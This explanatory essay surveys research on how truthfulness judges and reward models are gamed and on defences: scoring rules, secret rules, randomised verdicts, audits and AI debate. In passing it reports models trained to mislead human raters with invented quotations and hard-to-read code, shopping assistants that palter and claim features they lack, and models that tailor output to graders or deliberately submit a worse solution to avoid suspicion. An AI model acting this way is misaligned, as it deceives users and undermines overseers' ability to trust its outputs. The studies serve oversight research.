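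Both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search Google for each, so both share any weaknesses of that method. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which the researchers estimate would have cost about $4 per answer. One of the six results also looks suspicious. On the hard portion of a test called FACTORY, precision rose from 22% to 55% and supported claims from 8 to 20 per answer. Chen and colleagues say leading models of the time reached only about 40% on FACTORY. It would be surprising if an eight-billion-parameter model without web access had overtaken them by knowing more. This was also the only one of the six tests on which GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers, which would be consistent with the trained model having switched to easier facts related to the question.

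This does not justify dismissing the whole gain, because precision rose by at least 19 points on every test, and on the other five GPT-4o rated the new answers at least as highly as the old ones.

### Judges who cannot check

Unlike VeriScore, many judges used in training can't search for evidence, including people who have a few minutes to read a long answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from human judgments and then acts as the judge. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

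For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on chatbot users' preferences, and a specific one, trained on judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the code only for passing the two easiest tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but people's approval rose by 6 to 14 points.

| Task and judge | Wrong outputs people approved, before | After | All human judgments that were wrong, before | After |
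|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general judge | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specific judge | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves partway through. The model trained to write code produced tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the tests its evaluators thought to write. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often.

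The experiment on questions has a serious flaw. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the experiment's code and reports that the reward model never saw the story. The model answering the questions saw only the first few hundred words, which in about 87% of cases did not contain the answer. In those cases neither model could tell what was true, so training could only teach the answering model to sound right. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original set-up, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

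They then repeated the experiment with the general judge, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the judge's score rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the full story deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. However, those judges had other help, and the paper doesn't mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, because truncation affected only about a third of the problems and a judge that runs two easy tests is a realistic weak judge.

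The dispute narrows the finding and makes it more useful for truthfulness ratings. The flawed judge in effect rated claims without seeing the evidence, and training a model to satisfy it taught the model to persuade. When the model and the judge could both see the evidence, the same kind of training taught the model to answer correctly.

### Pleasing a customer

A model that has access to the truth can still learn not to report it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that could see a product's features when the customer could see only its price. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The study compared a Llama model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

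| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant knew the feature was present in 73% of the cases where it said so. After training, the share was 39%. The three situations were equally common, so a customer could have assumed a 33% chance without asking, and learned little from the trained assistant's "yes". Customers gave more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers the top rating.

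Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probability it gave each option in a multiple-choice question. After training, these estimates still followed the facts reasonably well, but the model's statements followed the estimates much less closely. The training had mostly weakened the link between the model's beliefs, as estimated, and its statements to customers.

The assistant's style changed too. In the shopping tests, paltering (misleading with true statements) rose by 57.8%, unsupported claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers by 26.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each rose by only 8% to 10%. The estimated loss to a customer from each palter almost doubled, and paltering replaced unsupported claims as the most damaging behavior.

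The figures for style are less reliable than those for features. A language model assigned the labels, and the people who checked them agreed with one another little better than chance, though the model matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The reward was based on customer satisfaction rather than truthfulness. A claim-by-claim truthfulness judge would have penalised the false statements about features but accepted the palters, which are true but misleading statements.

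### Models that reason about their grader

Both of these studies trained models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer from them how often a leading model of 2026 palters or invents evidence after training. For recent models, we have evidence of more deliberate behavior, which Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to attempt.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from developers' reports. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. A Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These are individual cases, mostly from technical tasks.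 They show that 2026 models can tailor answers to a grader, but not how often this makes their factual claims less truthful.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure how far it follows its grader, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards honesty, and the other that it rewards finishing the task by any means. In each set, the developer's leadership wanted the opposite. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model follows its grader.

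They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
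|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over users or developers during training, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the model's preference changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

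The 9% result is only somewhat encouraging. A model that believes its grader rewards honesty may be very honest, and a truthfulness judge could instil that belief. But because the honesty depends on the belief, the model may behave differently where it expects no judge, or one that is easy to fool. A truthfulness test would not reveal this if the model recognised it as a test. The released o3 also had safety training, so these percentages don't describe the product people used.

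Training on a wider variety of tasks could make a trick that works on one judge fail on the next, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards may score as well as one that does what its developers intend. In that case, training would not penalise it. They also expect further reinforcement learning to make this kind of prediction more common, since it earns high scores in many different environments. Working out what the judge rewards raises a model's score almost everywhere, even where the judge can check statistics and inventing them would fail.

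Developers could also train a model using a detector that looks for signs of lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that this can make the model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on how the training is set up.

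## Scoring rules, secrecy, randomness and audits

If a rater rewards gaming, its designer can change the rater's rule before looking for outside help. The designer can give the score less weight, change what the rater scores, hide the rule, add randomness to the verdict, or send some claims to a slower, more accurate check.

### Restating the claim first

Unusual wording can confuse a rater, so the rater can first rewrite each message as a plain claim and then judge that claim. Researchers call the rewriting step claim normalisation. "Our new bus lanes have cut journey times by a fifth" and "Thanks to the new lanes, bus trips take 20% less time" would both become "Bus journey times fell by 20% because of the new lanes", so they would get the same verdict.

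*Understanding before verifying* (2026) applies this to checking citations and lists earlier uses, such as turning a noisy social media post into a clear target for fact-checkers. These methods were built for text that is messy by accident, so their success doesn't show they would work on speakers who adapt.

Restating claims can hurt honest speakers. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) warns that general-purpose summaries may omit critical facts or add false ones. If a speaker writes that journeys are 8% shorter on weekdays and the rater drops "on weekdays", a true claim becomes a false one the speaker never made. Publishing the restated claim beside the verdict would at least let the speaker object.

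A dishonest speaker can respond by being vague. Neither simplifying nor restating a text can supply a figure the speaker left out. Restating doesn't help against paltering either. *SoK* notes that a restatement can preserve a claim's truth without preserving what it implies. The mayor's post about the number 12 would still pass.

### Rating what readers conclude

A rater could instead judge the belief a message produces. Chan and colleagues call content misleading if it is factually correct but its implied meaning is false or unsupported, and they count the inferences readers would typically draw.

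To measure this, a rater could show the mayor's post to one group of people and nothing to another, then ask both how much journey times fell. If the first group's typical answer is 18% and the second's is 6%, the post has moved readers away from the true figure of 5%. The original falsehood, the hedge, the question and the post about the number 12 would probably all fail this test, because they all suggest a cut of about a fifth.

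The method is slow, and it holds speakers responsible for their readers' mistakes. Some people will misread even a careful sentence, so the rater must decide how many misled readers to accept.

The result also depends on how much of the message people see, as with the misleading news previews that Li and colleagues studied. A mayor could put the citywide figure in the last paragraph of a linked page. A rater that read everything would judge the disclosure complete, even though most voters would see only the headline.

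### Charging for false and vague statements

Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a true claim, takes away 4 for a false one, and gives 0 for a statement too vague to check. A speaker who thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true expects

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

points from making it. This is above zero only when *p* is above 80%, so a speaker who cares only about points will make a checkable claim when at least 80% sure and otherwise stay vague. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses exactly these numbers to score question-answering products. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, gives the general rule. To make *t* the break-even probability, charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%.

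Most speakers also care about persuading people. The table adds made-up values for how much each version of the post helps the mayor, who knows the true figure is 5%.

| Post | Points from the rater | Value of persuading voters | Total | Total if vagueness costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut journey times by a fifth" | −4 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| "Cut journey times by 5%" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
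| "Made journeys much faster" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two true statements about the number 12 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty for errors deters the speaker from making the false claim, but the vague post then beats the correction because it persuades as well as the false claim does. Deducting 2 points for vagueness makes the correction a better option than the vague post. The misleading post about the number 12 remains the best option throughout, and it gains an extra point for containing two true statements.

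A penalty for vagueness also changes what honest speakers do when they are unsure. If a chatbot has to answer and loses 2 points for being vague, it does better to make a definite claim whenever the expected score for that claim, 5*p* − 4, exceeds −2, which happens when it is more than 40% sure. The penalty would then encourage some claims that are more likely false than true. To avoid this, the rater could penalize vague assertions but not a plain "I don't know".

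### Whether language models respond to a stated rule

These calculations assume that speakers respond to the rule. Moon (2026) tested this assumption in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. Moon prompted the models to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold, and described how abstentions would be scored.

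At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and not to the penalty for errors.

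Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Larger models do better. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' case study, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a model that never answered. A designer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating how likely each answer is to be right and withholding those that fall below it. This worked well at 50% in Moon's test. But when Moon fitted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at 75% than offering the models "I abstain" as an option. *Can Language Models Learn When to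 Abstain?* (2026) says that such a scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its own chance of being right.

### Hiding the rule

Secrecy looks like an easy defence because speakers can't calculate a best response to a rule they don't know. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine a designer who accounts for gaming but hides the rule. They define the price of opacity as the error rate when speakers have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it.

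The earlier cutoff example shows why this loss can be large. Speakers are willing to raise a score by up to 0.2, so the designer raises the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 and relies on everyone who starts between 0.6 and 0.8 to raise their score to 0.8. Suppose the designer hides the cutoff and speakers believe it is 0.75. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.75 raise their scores only to 0.75, those who start between 0.75 and 0.8 do nothing, and both groups fail. A guess that is 0.05 too low therefore makes every claim that starts between 0.6 and 0.8 lose its pass. If speakers guess 0.85 instead, only claims that start between 0.6 and 0.65 lose their pass, because their speakers think they can't reach the cutoff.

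Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who learned the lender's rule from examples of other people's results. Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants had few examples than when they knew the rule, and still about 4 points lower when each had 4,096. With few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under an open rule. Applicants with few contacts on the site had less to learn from, so secrecy hurt them most.

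The experiment counts against hiding a rule that the designer has already made stricter, but it doesn't show that secrecy is always harmful. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the "price of opacity", the error added by hiding a rule, can be negative, and that an ordinary rule kept secret can be more accurate than the best public one. Speakers can't game a rule while they know nothing about it, so this advantage depends on the rule staying secret.

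If anyone can query a rater, its rule won't stay secret for long. If a speaker could choose a claim's score and see the verdict, seven queries would locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, because each query halves the range. Speakers can't control a text's score that precisely, but they only need to find one draft that passes, and they can do that without knowing the rule. The laboratory tests showed that a few queries can be enough, and that a speaker can test drafts on a different rater. Speakers can also pool their results. Ghalme and colleagues describe a German project that collected people's credit reports to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit scorer.

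Secrecy offers even less protection when the speaker is a model in training, because every reward is the answer to a query.

### Passing some false claims on purpose

Even if speakers know the rule, the rater can make gaming less worthwhile by leaving part of the verdict to chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two possible scores. Half of all claims are false and score 1, while the rest are true and score 2. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses up half of what the speaker gains by passing.

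Every fixed rule gives 50% accuracy here. If the rater passes only claims that score 2, every speaker with a false claim makes the effort to reach 2, and everything passes. Passing everything or nothing also gives 50%.

If the rater passes every claim that scores 2 and a random half of those that score 1, faking would raise a false claim's chance of passing from 50% to 100%. That gain exactly offsets the burden of faking, so speakers leave their claims alone. All true claims pass and half of the false ones fail, so the rater is right 75% of the time. A reader can be 67% sure that a claim that passes is true, and certain that a claim that fails is false. The rating now carries 0.31 bits of information, compared with none before.

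Randomness helps less when speakers lose less by faking. If faking takes away only a tenth of what a speaker gains from passing, the rater has to pass 90% of false claims to deter it. Accuracy is then 55%, and the rating carries about 0.05 bits of information. Randomness therefore does little to deter rewordings that sacrifice almost nothing, though it could help against changes that make a message much less appealing.

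*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) combines randomness with a higher passing standard. Suppose claims' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, claims at 0.6 or above deserve to pass, and raising a score costs 2 per point. Even if the rater sets the cutoff at 1, every claim that starts at 0.5 or above can reach it.

Their remedy is to pass a score of 1 every time and lower scores only some of the time. A claim left at 0.6 would pass 20% of the time, one at 0.55 would pass 10% of the time, and one at 0.5 or below would never pass. A speaker at 0.55 who fakes a score of 1 raises the chance of passing by 90 percentage points, but the effort of faking, also 0.9, cancels the gain. If the rater passes scores from 0.6 to just below 1 slightly less often, faking becomes worthwhile for speakers whose claims start in that range. All the deserving claims then rise to 1 and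 pass. Undeserving claims between 0.5 and 0.6, which would all have passed under the fixed cutoff, now pass at most 20% of the time.

This accuracy requires honest speakers to put effort into making true claims look better. In the example, the deserving claims need an average increase of 0.2, which takes effort worth 40% of the value of passing. Perez-Richet and Skreta call such effort "productive falsification" and show that the best tests depend on it. If faking is even easier, the rater also has to fail some deserving claims, and if faking takes no effort, readers learn nothing from the test. The model assumes that faking is equally hard for everyone, so it doesn't solve the problem of unequal gaming ability.

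They also show that pass and fail grades are enough if readers only need to decide whether to accept a claim and can't see how much the speaker has faked. More grades become useful when readers can detect faking, because they can then discount each grade according to how much they observe. A platform could offer a rough version of this by recording how many drafts a speaker had tried on its rater.

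### Why random verdicts are hard to sustain

In Braverman and Garg's example, nobody fakes, so every claim that scores 1 is false. The rater could become perfectly accurate for a moment by rejecting them all, but speakers would then start faking again and accuracy would fall back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats the best fixed rule gives the rater a similar reason to deviate, so it works only if the rater is committed to following it. A public rater would also find it hard to defend passing claims it knew to be false.

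One suggestion is to give the rater noisier information rather than have it promise to ignore good information, because the promise is harder to keep. In one example, this improves accuracy and also removes a disadvantage for a minority group whose costs of gaming differ from the majority's.

A speaker can also get around random verdicts by submitting draft after draft until one passes. To prevent this, the rater would have to use the same random draw for every version of a claim, which requires it to recognise rewordings.

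In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of randomness on a language model judge. The judge scored answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and the researchers ignored a random part of the list at each training step. A stronger judge, not used in training, measured the quality of the answers.

Dropping about half the criteria each time slowed the decline in scores but didn't stop it. On science questions, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the full list of criteria fell 21.5 points from its peak on the stronger judge's scale, compared with 16.4 points when criteria were dropped. On medical questions, dropping criteria raised the average score late in training only from 28.2 to 30.1.

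Unlike Braverman and Garg's randomness, which changes the average payoff from gaming, randomly dropping criteria leaves the average ranking of answers unchanged and makes each round of training noisier. A trick that satisfies one criterion becomes less reliable, but one that satisfies many still works. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results. They present their explanation as an intuition, and none of their criteria lists was designed to measure truthfulness alone.

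### Auditing a few claims

A rater can use randomness to choose which claims get a better check, rather than which claims pass. A fast rater judges every claim, and a slower auditor, such as a journalist with access to the timing data, examines a small random share of those that pass.

Let a pass be worth *V* to the speaker, let *q* be the probability that an audit exposes a false claim, and let *L* be the fine. A speaker who is caught loses the pass and pays the fine, so the expected gain from a false claim is

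(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*.

If a pass is worth *V* to the speaker, audits expose a fraction *q* of false claims, and an exposed speaker loses the pass and pays a fine *L*, then lying gains the speaker nothing on average when *q*(*V* + *L*) is at least *V*. For example, if a pass is worth 1 and audits expose 5% of false claims, the total loss must be at least 20, so the fine must be at least 19. If the audit comes after voters have believed the claim, the speaker keeps the benefit, and the fine must be at least 20. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that report their reasoning, with an extra term for the resources needed to prepare each kind of report.

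The fine can be smaller if the speaker has an honest way to pass. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by misreporting assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught costs a total of 2. With a 5% chance of detection, misreporting costs 0.2 plus an expected 0.1, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0 in total, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%, where the expected loss from being caught equals the 0.4 saved by lying. Audits can therefore matter as much as the rule in determining whether applicants game it or improve. For careless speakers, making the correct figure easier to find would have a similar effect to auditing more.

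### Limited fines and auditors who make mistakes

A platform can suspend an account or attach a warning to it, but it can't impose a fine of any size it likes. The table gives the smallest share of claims the auditor must check, with fines expressed as multiples of the value of a pass.

| Largest possible fine | Auditor catches every false claim | Auditor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the speaker only loses the pass) | 100% | Impossible |
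| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% |

Without a fine, even a perfect auditor has to check everything, so the fast rater saves no work. The second column is also optimistic for truthfulness ratings. The false claims that reach the auditor have already fooled the fast rater, and wording that fools one may fool the other. The auditor's error rate could therefore be much higher on these claims than on ordinary ones. If the auditor checks only literal truth, the mayor's post about the number 12 will pass every audit, and no fine will deter it.

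In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) look for ways to get honest self-reports with as few checks as possible. They find the problem much harder when the checks are noisy.

Auditors also accuse honest people. Suppose an auditor wrongly condemns 2% of the true claims it checks. If it checks 5% of claims and a condemned speaker loses a total of 20, one honest speaker in 1,000 suffers that loss. If it checks 50% and the total loss is 2, one in 100 does. Both systems deter dishonest speakers equally. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, because checks cost it money, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. They also find that auditing more than is needed to deter gaming makes society worse off.

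When penalties are too small to deter every lie, the rater can reduce how much people gain by lying. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study people competing for one prize, where the winner faces a limited penalty if their claim proves false. With many competitors, the best scheme shortlists everyone whose claim is above a threshold, adds some of those below it, and picks the winner at random. People with weak claims have some chance of winning, so they gain less by exaggerating. With few competitors, the highest claim wins, but the scheme limits how high or low a claim can be.

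### Checking only claims that would change the decision

Random audits check many claims that make no difference to the outcome. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) shows how to avoid this when several people want one thing, such as a grant, and each knows how much good they would do with it. The organisation awarding it can't charge them, but it can pay to check what they say.

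The best scheme has a default winner and a threshold. If nobody else makes a claim above the threshold, the default winner gets the grant and the organisation checks nobody. Otherwise, it checks the person whose claim is strongest after subtracting the cost of checking it, and awards them the grant if the claim is true. Nobody gains by lying, because an exaggerated claim can change the outcome only by triggering a check.

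Suppose two applicants are each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and each check reduces the organisation's result by 0.08. Ben-Porath and colleagues' formula implies that the organisation should check only if the second applicant claims more than 0.4. Its average result is then about 0.61, compared with 0.59 if it always checks the higher claim and 0.50 if it never checks.

A platform choosing which answer to show at the top of a page could use the same approach, showing an established source by default and checking a rival answer only if the rival claimed something important enough to replace it. The drawback is that the default sometimes wins when a rival is better. In the example, a default applicant worth 0.1 beats a rival worth 0.39, and neither is checked.

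Speakers also have a reason to make themselves hard to check, because the scheme is more likely to make someone the default when they are harder to check. A company might then base its claims on private data or very long documents. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that an organisation may need to depart from their scheme when people can affect how hard they are to check.

They also consider fining liars a limited amount *L*, measured in units of what winning is worth. The organisation then needs to check with probability only 1/(1 + *L*), so a fine of 19 times the value of winning again allows it to check just 5% of the time. The scheme remains nearly optimal if checks are slightly inaccurate. If checks are pure noise, the organisation should choose whoever looks best beforehand.

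### Keeping the promise to audit

If speakers expect audits and therefore tell the truth, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor no longer has a reason to continue. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) makes this point about a regulator, which would stop paying for audits unless it had committed to them in advance. Once speakers realise this, audits no longer deter them from lying. Requiring the auditor to spend a fixed budget on audits would help.

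Commitment also matters when a rater tests the same speaker over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps testing a worker on probation. An employer who can't commit to future tests either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake. An employer who can commit uses the same test throughout, even when almost certain what the worker is like.

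Concentrating audits on bold claims can create another loophole, because a speaker can attract less scrutiny by sounding modest. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the chance of a check depends on the report, a model can avoid scrutiny of a factor by reporting that the factor didn't matter. The proposed fix spreads part of the audit budget, such as 10%, across all factors regardless of the report, so that each has some minimum chance of a check. The rest goes to the factors that the model calls important. For claims, this means auditing some vague and modest statements too.

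AI developers could use a stronger judge to audit answers during training. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge only to measure quality. It cost 20 times as much per word as the judge they trained against, so using it on 5% of answers would double the cost of judging.

Fines may be less effective in training than the formula suggests. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the model writes 16 answers to each question. If the developer audited 5% of answers at random, 44% of these groups of 16 would contain no audited answer, and gaming in them would go unpunished. The training method also divides the distance between each answer's score and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. However large the fine, no answer in a group of 16 can then fall more than about 3.9 standard deviations below the average. The developer therefore can't make up for rare audits by raising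 the fine alone.

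## Opposing speakers, peer comparison and later outcomes

The defences described so far require the rater to find the flaw in a message or pay an auditor to look for it. Often somebody else already knows about the flaw. The mayor's rivals know that the number 12 is unusual, and passengers on the other routes know how long their own journeys take. Next year's timing data will also come out whatever the mayor writes today. A rater can use all of this information, which the mayor can't reword.

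### An opponent who gains by exposing an omission

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

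A debate can be much shorter than a full proof because the debaters pursue only the point they disagree on. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

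An opponent can also expose an omission. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish a statement that the other debater shows to be misleading, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. This changes the mayor's best response. With the made-up values used earlier for scoring rules, the post about the number 12 was worth 5 to the mayor and the correction 1.5. Suppose an opponent supplies the citywide average in a share *q* of cases, and the judge then treats the post as false, which costs the mayor 4 points and all of its persuasive value. The post is now worth

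5(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 5 − 9*q*.

This falls below 1.5 once *q* exceeds 39%. So if an opponent catches the omission 40% of the time, the correction is the mayor's best choice, as long as the reply reaches the voters who saw the post.

An opponent who is rewarded for winning has a reason to keep checking posts even after speakers become honest, when an auditor would have little reason to continue. However, the opponent has the same reason to attack honest posts.

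Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. A rater that uses opponents should therefore make the speaker commit to a precise claim before the opponent replies.

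### Judges who could not see the evidence

In early tests with language models, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had debaters read a science-fiction story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tested a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

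| What the judge had | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. AI judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with a more persuasive single adviser. This is the best early evidence that pressure to persuade can improve judges' accuracy when speakers face an opponent.

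Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with a single adviser on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate again did better. But where the debaters had no private information, debate gave weak judges little or no advantage over answering the question alone. Where there was an article to read, every judge did best by reading it. A rater with access to the timing data should therefore examine them before hearing arguments about them.

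Debate did help when a speaker was free to choose its side and chose to defend the wrong answer. Judges rejected the wrong answer much more often when an opponent had challenged it, although they also accepted right answers somewhat less often.

### Debates about disputed facts

The test closest to truthfulness ratings used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptics, judge some of these claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy barely changed with a single adviser (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the single adviser argued for the wrong one.

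Results from 2026 are less even. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large gain that still left them not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

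A vote weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges improved their accuracy significantly. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was correct than when it was incorrect. This is one more reason to doubt that a panel of similar raters will correct its members' errors.

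*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but a designer could test it with little effort before relying on a critic.

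Style can still sway a judge who hears both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about which suspect had committed a crime. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. This moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge.

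*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI models arguing without an opponent were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when the listener had little confidence either way. Truths were more persuasive mainly to listeners who already believed them. Readers mostly consult a rater about things they are unsure of, so an opponent has to supply checkable facts rather than rely on sounding more convincing.

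### Training with a critic

All these experiments used models that had already been trained. The harder test is whether a critic can protect a judge from being misled while the speaker is being trained to win the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

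Without a critic, the judge's scores again kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic rewarded for the share of the judge's votes that the speaker lost, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7% instead of 72.6%) and stayed there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

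The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers stopped this by penalising critiques above a limit of at most 150 words, but the limit keeps a critic from explaining a complicated objection. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The method also suits mathematics, because each answer is right or wrong. Nobody has shown that a critic trained this way would learn to point out what a true statement omits.

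### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

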